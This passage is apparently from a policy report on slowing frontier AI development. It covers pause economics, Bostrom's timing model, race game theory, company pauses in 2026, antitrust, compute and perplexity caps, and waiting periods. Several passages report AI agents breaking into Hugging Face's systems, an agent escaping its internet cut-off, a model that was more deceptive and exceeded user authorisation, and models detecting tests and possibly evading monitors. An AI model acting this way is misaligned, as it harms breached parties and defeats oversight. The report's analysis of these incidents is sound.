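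A country that delays alone uses up its lead. If it is six months ahead and stops for a year, a rival overtakes it halfway through, and the safety of the next step then depends on the rival's precautions. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland agrees that the American lead over China is much shorter than the time needed, but concludes that the two countries probably have to slow down together.

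Another drawback of a pause is overhang, the unused capacity to build better AI that can accumulate while the pause lasts. Suppose a pause stops companies from training more capable models but not from buying chips or improving algorithms. If chip capacity grows 3.3-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency sixfold, a developer could resume after one year with the equivalent of 20 times as much compute, and after two years with almost 400 times. Capabilities could then jump, whereas without the pause developers would have made the same progress in smaller steps and could have learned from each model.

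An overhang shortens the delay from a pause, because developers catch up quickly afterwards, but it doesn't make AI more advanced than it would have been without the pause. It also raises the risk if one large step is more dangerous than several small ones, which seems likely, since people would have less experience with intermediate systems. Governments could avoid one large step by lifting the restrictions in stages, and companies might buy fewer chips if they weren't allowed to train on them. The extra compute could even be useful, since in Gan's model of a pause, a developer can resume at its old pace with a smaller share of its chips and use the rest for safety research.

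### Bostrom's calculation

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) gives much more weight to the people who die during a delay. He thinks building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a fatal condition than Russian roulette, because everyone alive today will otherwise die within decades.

The paper takes a person-affecting view, which here means that it counts only the interests of people who already exist. If humanity dies out, the people who would have been born later don't count as a loss.

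Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, he assumes, people have an average of 40 years left to live. With it, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it increases life expectancy when

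(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97 percent. That limit depends heavily on the assumed life expectancy of 1,400 years. If superintelligence raised life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, the limit would be 33 percent.

Since people can also launch later, Bostrom adds safety research that steadily lowers the risk of catastrophe. He writes p₀ for the risk if they launch today and r for the rate at which research reduces it. The yearly risk of death is m₀ before the launch (1/40, or 2.5 percent) and m₁ after a successful one (1/1,400). Life expectancy is then highest if people wait for

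t = (1/r) · ln[p₀ · (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

years, or launch at once if the result is negative. This is the state and step calculation again, except that the state risk is now the ordinary risk of dying. Waiting stops being worthwhile once the risk of catastrophe has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

If research reduces the risk by 10 percent a year, for example, r is about 0.105 and the cut-off is 19 percent. If the risk starts at 50 percent, people should wait 9.4 years and then accept a 19 percent chance that everyone dies. The table gives the cut-off for several rates of safety progress, along with the waiting times reported in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

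| Yearly fall in risk | Cut-off for launching | Wait from 20 percent risk | Wait from 50 percent risk | Wait from 80 percent risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97 percent | None | None | None |
| 1 percent | 69 percent | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10 percent | 19 percent | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50 percent | 3.4 percent | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90 percent | 1 percent | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

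Waiting longest makes sense when the initial risk is high and safety improves at a moderate pace. If safety improves very slowly, waiting is often pointless, while very fast progress soon removes the need to wait.

Other assumptions usually don't change the waiting times much when safety research makes reasonable progress. For example, the 9.4-year wait becomes 11.3 years if people care 3 percent less about each successive year. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the wait falls to 6.7 years, and if people are also reluctant to gamble with their lives, it rises to 8.4.

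### Moving fast and pausing late

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once developers have an AI system that could become superintelligent, because researchers can then study that system directly and use it to help with their work. He therefore favours an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly to that point and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

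In one of Bostrom's scenarios, such a system is five years away, and research reduces the risk by 5 percent a year until then. Once the system exists, research reduces the risk at an annual rate of 70 percent for almost four months, 25 percent for the next year, and 5 percent after that. If the risk starts at 50 percent, the best pause lasts 1.3 years. If developers could build the system immediately, the best choice in his calculation would be to do so and then pause for the same 1.3 years.

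The next table uses his figures to work out the risk at launch, with and without the rush and the pause.

| Development | Pause before launch | Time until launch | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal speed | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 20 percent |
| Immediate | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 26 percent |
| Normal speed | None | 5 years | 39 percent |
| Immediate | None | None | 50 percent |

Rushing adds 6 percentage points to the risk if the pause follows. In Bostrom's calculation, getting the benefits five years earlier outweighs that added risk. But if competition prevents the pause, developers who rushed will launch at a 50 percent risk, the worst result in the table. His advice to move fast therefore depends on developers being able to pause later, and he acknowledges that any lead a developer has now is only a few months.

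He also lists many ways a pause could go wrong. Governments might exempt military projects, or researchers might continue in secret. A short moratorium might become permanent, or last until superintelligence could run on consumer hardware, by which point nobody could control it. He finds a pause by the leading developer relatively attractive because it ends when a competitor catches up. That also limits how much the pause can improve safety.

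### Future generations and consent

The strongest objection to Bostrom's calculation is that it leaves out future generations. In a footnote, he says the risk of catastrophe could also stand for the expected fraction of people who die. A 20 percent chance that everyone dies then counts the same as the certain death of one person in five. People who care whether humanity continues would not treat these as equal, because in the second case most people survive and can have children.

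Counting future people can make the best wait much longer. For them, the relevant state risk is the chance that something else destroys humanity during the wait, rather than the 2.5 percent a year at which individuals die. Suppose that chance is 0.1 percent a year, a figure chosen only for illustration. With an initial risk of 50 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, the best wait is then about 38 years instead of 9.4, by which time the risk has fallen to just below 1 percent.

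In a note on the forum version, Bostrom says that he had also planned to analyse the timing that minimises the risk to humanity, but set this aside for future work "which might never get done". He adds that finding the best timing all things considered requires taking other important factors into account, and he writes in the paper that its analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

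Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, isn't satisfied with these disclaimers. In *Full speed ahead!*, he accuses Bostrom of setting up a motte-and-bailey, the tactic of making a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. Bostrom can present a case for speed, then tell critics he was only working out what one moral view implies. The charge is somewhat unfair, since the limitation is in the paper's subtitle, "Mundane Considerations for Existing People". But the comparison with surgery and the slogan about harbours are easy to repeat without the moral assumption behind them, so Häggström has reason to worry about how policymakers will use them.

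He also objects that many living people care about future generations, not only about having long and pleasant lives themselves. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. Bostrom discusses people's concern for others who are already alive, but not for future generations. He argues that the wishes of old people who want more time for their grandchildren roughly cancel out those of young people who want cures for their grandparents.

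Other economic models can give very different answers. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) examines how much extinction risk a planner should accept in return for faster growth. If the value of extra consumption falls steeply enough as people get richer, the planner should accept very little, however fast AI makes the economy grow. If it falls more slowly, the planner can accept much more, and the growth rate matters more. The model measures benefits by consumption rather than length of life, so it doesn't refute Bostrom's figures, but it shows that a large benefit doesn't always justify a large risk.

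Medicine might also lengthen lives without superintelligence. Bostrom tests an extreme case in which the yearly risk of death falls to 1/1,400 before the launch. In the five-year scenario, the best pause then rises from 1.3 years to 6.3. Research on ageing could therefore reduce the harm of waiting for safer AI.

Even if Bostrom's moral view were right, no single launch date would suit everybody. He acknowledges that old, sick and poor people have more to gain from an early launch, while young and comfortable people have more to lose. Häggström thinks developers should have the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population before they take such a risk, and he criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. No existing institution could hold a worldwide vote on this, so his condition would require a long delay.

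## Restraint by AI developers

An AI company can slow down without asking anyone, because it decides what its chips do. OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some of their training in 2026. The halts were short, partly because a company that slows down alone bears all the disadvantages, while everyone shares the gain in safety.

### The race problem

Suppose two companies, A and B, compete for a market worth 100. If both are careful, each has an even chance of winning, and there is a 10 percent risk of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. If only one rushes, it wins nine times out of ten, but the risk rises to 30 percent. If both rush, their chances are even again and the risk is 50 percent. The table gives the average payoffs, with A's first.

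| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 45, 45 | 7, 63 |
| A rushes | 63, 7 | 25, 25 |

A and B each gain 18 by rushing, whatever the other does. Both therefore rush and get 25 each, although each would have got 45 if neither had rushed. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) calls this a race to the bottom and argues that companies could keep cutting their spending on safety until winning was barely worth it.

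A penalty of more than 18 for rushing would make caution the better choice. Sharing the prize, an idea that *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explores, would do the same. If the loser received a third of the winnings, neither company would gain by rushing.

Greater danger can also change the companies' incentives. If the risk were 60 percent when one company rushed and 75 percent when both did, a company that rushed against a careful rival would get only 36 instead of 45. But against a rival that rushed, it would get 4 by being careful and 12.5 by rushing. Each company would then be careful only if it trusted the other to be careful too, so verification would help a great deal. OpenAI complains in *People must remain in control of the future* that it increasingly makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards.

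Fear of a catastrophe may not be enough to make developers hold back, however. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a model in which rivals race however large the shared catastrophe would be. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some evidence from real people, who played a two-player game. Unsafe moves brought larger immediate rewards and sped players up, but made a setback more likely if they won or tied. Players took more of these risks when they were behind. The setback hit only the player who took the risk, so the experiment doesn't show how people treat a danger that everyone shares.

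### More rivals and narrower leads

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) extends the race to any number of teams, n. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so when μ is high, capability matters more than skimping on safety. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

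Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s · e more than letting a rival win. But the team also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

s = μ / (e · n)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. Doubling the number of teams therefore halves the safety level.

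If everyone knows everyone's capability, the most capable team always wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the runner-up, Δ (delta). To overtake, the runner-up would have to lower its own safety to s − Δ. That isn't worth doing if letting the leader win, which is worth s · (1 − e), is at least as good. The leader can therefore afford a safety level of

s = Δ / e

When e is 1, a leader that is 0.5 ahead can be fairly careful and faces a 50 percent risk of disaster, but the risk is 90 percent if it is only 0.1 ahead. The table gives the average risk for μ = 1.

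| Teams | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows capabilities | Risk if everyone knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 percent | 42 percent |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60 percent | 67 percent |
| 2 | 1 | 50 percent | 67 percent |
| 5 | 1 | 80 percent | 83 percent |

These figures show how strongly rivalry can discourage caution, though they aren't forecasts. The one exception is that adding teams can lower the risk if skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

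In Armstrong and colleagues' model, close rivals take more risks when they can see each other's capabilities. This result is surprising, and awkward for OpenAI, which now publishes how its models' perplexity (a measure of how well they predict text) has improved over time. But the teams in the model can't make agreements. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy makes trust harder to build, and companies could hardly keep to a shared limit they couldn't measure.

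Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how little one company can reduce the risk of catastrophe by slowing down alone. In the main scenario, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe on the way. If all three limited capability research to the level that was best for them jointly, they would take 69 months and the risk would be 6 percent. If only one did so, the risk would fall to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so the differences between these cases are more informative than the absolute figures.

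### From the 2023 letter to the employees' statement

In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI developers to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 20,000 people signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The letter asked governments to impose a moratorium if developers didn't pause quickly. No leading developer paused, and no government imposed a moratorium. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced a new AI company, xAI, that July.

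In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed the next large appeal, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. This was a smaller request than the previous appeal had made, because the signatories wanted the ability to slow down but did not ask anyone to do so yet. They included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

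The signatories didn't agree on much beyond that. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, one Google employee thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because they thought a planned approach would be better than a panicked one. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that no actor was willing to stop alone.

### The pauses and Amodei's three steps

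OpenAI started to hold back some work after its models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July. On 18 August, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer, while smaller runs continued. Other research and work on customer products also continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

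Anthropic told reporters that its own safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Two weeks later it disclosed that, after incidents of its own, it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed both pauses but wanted predictable and verifiable pacing instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down" (quoted in Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026).

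On 12 September Amodei proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access like that of employees, so that they can check how it trains its models and whether it keeps its promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
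3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and has since begun working with such evaluators. Evaluators alone don't slow anything down, but they could let rivals check whether a company has kept a promise to slow down. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the proposal for evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. Musk also said AI development needed to slow down. A Google scientist commenting on the July statement said that Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, had already publicly supported having the ability to slow down.

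Later that month OpenAI paused again, after one of its agents reached an outside chatbot while it was supposed to be training without internet access. The pause covered training and evaluation of the company's most capable models and lasted 11 days, until 1 October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). OpenAI then restarted without live internet access. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the company's testing agents had found weaknesses in almost every service that still connected the training systems to the outside.

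OpenAI also scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to go beyond what users had authorised. The company planned to keep training the underlying model for later versions.

On 30 November Anthropic announced another delay, this time without a preceding accident. It said it would wait until at least January to pretrain its next model. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called the decision proactive. He also announced an experimental waiting period before Anthropic uses new frontier models in capability research.

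| Announced in 2026 | Company | What it halted | For how long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Smaller runs, other research, products |
| Around 1 September | Anthropic | Some training of unreleased models | Several weeks | Other training |
| Late September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | Work on less capable models |
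| About a week later | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Permanently | Training from the same underlying model |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Work outside that training run |

In the payoff table, neither company would hold back. But a developer whose models break into other companies' computers risks losing customers and being sued, so the summer and September pauses were partly in the companies' own interest. That makes the pauses weak evidence that a company will give up an advantage to reduce a shared danger. Anthropic's November delay is better evidence, though the company gave up very little time.

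Amodei thinks competition can also encourage caution, in what he calls a "race to the top". He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. OpenAI's quick promise to admit evaluators fits this account. But admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than losing months of progress, so the same pressure may not persuade companies to slow down.

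### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

- The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use.
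- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it as well.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives the reports.

The signatories also promised to meet regularly to set safety standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it and it sets no penalties. It doesn't appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company could choose its own. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but didn't sign.

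The accord also lets each company set its own pace. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Audits could make AI safer by catching problems or pushing companies to do more safety work, but in Gan's model, companies respond to better safety by speeding up. If all three companies raised the share of compute they devote to safety from 5 to 25 percent, the risk would fall only from 75 to 54 percent. If they also accepted a common limit on capability research, it would fall to about 4 percent.

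### Whether progress slowed

The pauses have had no clear effect on measured progress. In its October assessment, METR found that Anthropic's progress had sped up over the previous year, even though that year included a pause of several weeks. But a yearly average could easily hide a short slowdown.

OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its new safety requirements slow its releases. This is probably true, since the company dropped GPT-6.1 Astra. But GPT-6 Astra came out in September and GPT-6.2 Astra was available by early December, so customers waited about three months at most for a better version.

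Competitors showed little sign of slowing down in response. When OpenAI announced its August pause, Meta was speeding up, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. One company's delay may also be hard to detect, since Lifland expects Anthropic's latest one to put off dangerous capabilities by only a few days.

### How long one company can wait

A company's lead limits how long it can hold back before others overtake it. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about AI research, calculated in December 2026 that the best open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. That model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is Chinese, and he put the best American one about six months behind. In October, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

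A company with a three-month lead can fall three months behind its original schedule before others catch up. It could stop completely for three months or work at half speed for six. Working at half speed may be better, because it gives safety researchers longer to study each model before the next one arrives.

The leading companies also have stronger unreleased models, so their lead over open-weight models is probably longer than Raschka's figure. If followers learn by copying the leader, they will also slow somewhat when the leader slows. But competitors with closed models may be closer behind. Musk predicted in November that his company's next major model would overtake Anthropic's Opus 5.5 within two or three months, although this was a rival's boast and not based on a measurement.

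A leading developer can limit its losses by making restraint conditional. When OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, the blogger thezvi suggested in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Anthropic hold back its next large models until the end of the year, unless OpenAI released an upgrade or someone else caught up. The leader would give up little, but the restraint would end just as competition became closest, when the race model predicts the least caution.

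None of these leads is nearly as long as the extra year or two that Amodei wants, let alone the many years that Lifland thinks are necessary. A single company could use its lead to fix a particular problem, such as a leak in its training systems. To delay longer, it would need its competitors to slow down too.

### Antitrust law

Competitors who agree to slow down may be breaking the law. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement to hold back better models would make customers wait for them and give each company less reason to improve its products. Good intentions may not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding, rejecting its argument that price competition would endanger public safety.

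Companies have more freedom to develop safety standards together. Gan cites Justice Department guidance under which qualifying research ventures and work on standards receive a "rule of reason" review, which weighs their benefits against any harm to competition. Sharing a test for dangerous behaviour is therefore legally safer than agreeing when to train or release a model, although an agreement on timing would do much more to slow the race.

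On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, according to the Associated Press. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Similar public statements alone don't prove an agreement, and American law generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for new rules. But even an unsuccessful lawsuit could discourage companies from discussing the details of a common limit.

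Amodei has asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman says that companies needn't wait for an exemption before addressing safety. OpenAI doesn't need an exemption to admit evaluators or pause its own training, but it might need one to agree on dates with Anthropic. When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about this in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A broad exemption could also protect agreements that have little to do with safety. A legal limit would largely avoid the antitrust problem, because companies would be obeying a law instead of making a private agreement.

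### Whether restraint protects the leading companies

Critics suspect that the largest developers want rules because rules would protect them from competition. Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, or shaping regulation to suit itself. The government gave critics some grounds for suspicion in August, when it met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other large companies to settle how it would handle frontier models, and kept the resulting rules private. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller developers were unhappy about this.

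Safety rules can also cost small companies a larger share of their revenue. If audits and security cost $50 million a year, they take 0.5 percent of revenue at a company that earns $10 billion, but 50 percent at one that earns $100 million. Some costs, however, grow with the size of the company. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the model activity it covers.

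One argument is that the leading developers have the most to lose from slowing down. OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". Governments could exempt small developers until they approached the frontier, so that a start-up making a specialised medical model wouldn't need the same audits as OpenAI.

Whether the charge is fair depends on what the rules restrict. If a limit on speed applied only to the most advanced models, companies behind the frontier could catch up, and the leaders would lose part of their advantage. If every company had to slow down equally, the leaders would stay ahead for longer. Expensive audits for everyone would protect the leaders most, since they could keep advancing while some smaller competitors dropped out.

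## Legal limits on the speed of AI development

A law could hold every company in a country to the same pace, so that none of them would fall behind a domestic rival by being careful. The most detailed American proposal comes from Dario Amodei. In an essay published on 30 November 2026, Amodei outlines a federal law based on five principles:

1. Developers assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
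2. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, test frontier models. The government can block a model's release, or its training and use inside the company, if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
3. Independent evaluators work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
4. Companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones.
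5. The government can block models that pass certain capability thresholds if safety and security have not improved to match.

Companies that followed all the rules would still be liable for harm they caused, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

Congress has not passed any of this. Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill in the autumn, but it left out the ideas about pacing. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi quotes the company's head of federal affairs, who said the pacing ideas were so new that staff were still working out whether and how to put them into legal language. President Trump dismissed pacing in September, though Lotz notes that the balance of power in Washington will soon shift.

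### Training compute

The compute used to train a model is the simplest thing to limit, because a developer can estimate it before training starts. Lawmakers already use it to decide which models need extra care. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models that take more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, including later fine-tuning, according to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The European Union's threshold is 10²⁵ operations. Developers may train models above either threshold, but they must then meet safety and reporting requirements.

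A cap would forbid training runs above a set amount of computation, but it would weaken as algorithms improved. If a government banned runs above 10²⁶ operations and algorithmic efficiency kept improving sixfold a year, then after one year a legal run could match what would have taken 6 × 10²⁶ operations when the ban began.

| Years after the cap | Operations needed to match today's 10²⁶ model | Largest legal run, in today's terms |
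|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 6 × 10²⁶ |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 3.6 × 10²⁷ |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 2.2 × 10²⁸ |

After three years of sixfold annual gains in efficiency, a developer could legally train the equivalent of a model 216 times over today's limit, or 27 times over if efficiency only tripled each year.

The cap would still slow progress. If training runs would otherwise have grown 3.3-fold a year, in line with the world's chip capacity, then compute and algorithms together would have improved about 20-fold a year. With compute frozen, only algorithms would improve, at sixfold a year, and a year's progress would take about 20 months. To stop progress completely, the government would have to halve the cap every four and a half months. If algorithmic efficiency were improving only 1.5-fold a year, it would have to halve the cap every 20 months instead. Nobody knows the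 true rate well enough to write it into a law.

Jared Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published by Anthropic on 4 December 2026, shows that a fixed compute threshold can miss frontier models. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

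His colleague Sam McCandlish said that relying on the 10²⁶ threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ instead. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, that tenfold reduction offsets about 15 months of improvement.

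Lawmakers also have to decide which compute to count. When they first chose these thresholds, pretraining took 90 to 99 percent of a model's training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Developers now also use other methods, such as training small models on data written by large ones, and the rules often don't count the compute these methods use. A small model can therefore benefit from a lot of compute that isn't included in its own total.

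Lifland prefers to cap all the compute a company uses for AI research and development. This would limit the experiments that produce better algorithms as well as the training runs. In the earlier example, where research depends equally on AI labour and experimental compute and λ is 0.7, halving the compute for experiments would at first cut the growth rate of efficiency by about a fifth. Efficiency would then improve roughly fourfold a year instead of sixfold. The cap would weaken more slowly than one on single training runs, but inspectors would have to distinguish computing for research from computing that serves customers, which often uses the same chips.

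### Measured capability

A limit on capability would not depend on guessing how fast algorithms improve, but somebody has to measure capability. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a measure in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* in November 2026. It uses perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text it has not seen:

log-perplexity = −(average of ln p)

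Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Lower scores are better, and a model that always gave the right token a 50 percent chance would score 0.69. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test data, which corresponds to a typical probability of 37 percent. GPT-4 scored 0.91, or 40 percent. When OpenAI's models reached 0.76, or 47 percent, they started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be.

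He wants developers to agree on a perplexity score that none of them will pass until they can monitor AI much better, for example with a successor to today's practice of reading the reasoning that models write out. A perplexity limit has a practical advantage because developers can check the score during pretraining and stop when they reach the limit.

Kaplan wrote his paper in reply to this proposal. He argues that reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its perplexity, and he compares OpenAI's scores with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures.

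| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. OpenAI's graph supports Kaplan's point. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi notes that the graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later.

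Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity doesn't capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning and is hard to compare between companies that use different data. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's figures because they come from its internal code, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*.

Kaplan also warns that any measure gets less reliable once developers have a reason to game it. If a law limited only pretraining, developers would probably do more reinforcement learning, and badly designed rewards can teach a model to maximise its score instead of doing what people want. On Anthropic's automated tests, misbehaviour scores were lower for larger recent models, falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. But Kaplan adds that models have become better at recognising when they are being tested, which may explain some of the improvement.

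He would combine several checks rather than rely on a single number. Developers would run capability benchmarks after all training is finished, test directly whether a model can evade monitoring, and track how much AI is speeding up their research. Outside auditors would work inside the company, and developers would wait before using a new model to build its successor.

These measures can fail too. Benchmarks are imprecise. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.5 Pro a score of 161.7 on its index, with a range of 159 to 165. The best score had been rising by about 1.25 points a month, so that range covers nearly five months of progress. A developer could also raise a model's score without making it more capable elsewhere by training it on questions like those in the benchmark, or keep the score down by leaving out its best tools during the test. A model that is good at evading monitors might hide that ability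 as well. Because these tests come after training, they can stop a company from using a dangerous model but not from creating it, which matters if spies could steal it.

Under Amodei's capability thresholds, someone would also have to judge whether safety has improved enough to match. Lifland thinks people will inevitably dispute such decisions because so little is known about how to assess these risks. He still wants the government to be able to block models, because he trusts companies even less to weigh the risks of their work against the public's interest.

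### Waiting periods

A waiting period is aimed at recursive self-improvement. The rule would work in four steps:

1. A company finishes training a model that is significantly more capable than earlier ones, and the clock starts.
2. Until the time is up, the company may not use the model to make later models more capable. Its researchers can keep working with older models.
3. People study the new model in the meantime. A government agency could extend the wait.
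4. The company may then use the model in its research. If that work produces another major advance, the newer model has a waiting period of its own.

Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that safety work is exempt and that Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

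The delay depends on how much the new model would have helped. Suppose the next model would take 120 days to develop with the old model's help. The table shows how many days development takes if researchers use the old model during the wait and the new one afterwards.

| Speed of research with the new model | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as fast | 100 | 102 | 110 | 115 |
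| 2 times as fast | 60 | 67 | 90 | 105 |
| 10 times as fast | 12 | 25 | 66 | 93 |

The rule delays development only a little while people still do most of the research, and much more when AI does nearly all of it. A 60-day wait adds 10 days in the top row and 54 in the bottom one. If each model helps to build the next, a 60-day wait would allow only about six successive models a year, and a 90-day wait about four, however fast the models worked.

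Lifland's group estimates that a legally required waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. The estimate assumes that the law takes effect in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. If Anthropic kept its 14-day wait throughout, the full automation of AI research would be delayed by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Lifland thinks the waiting period is promising but should be longer.

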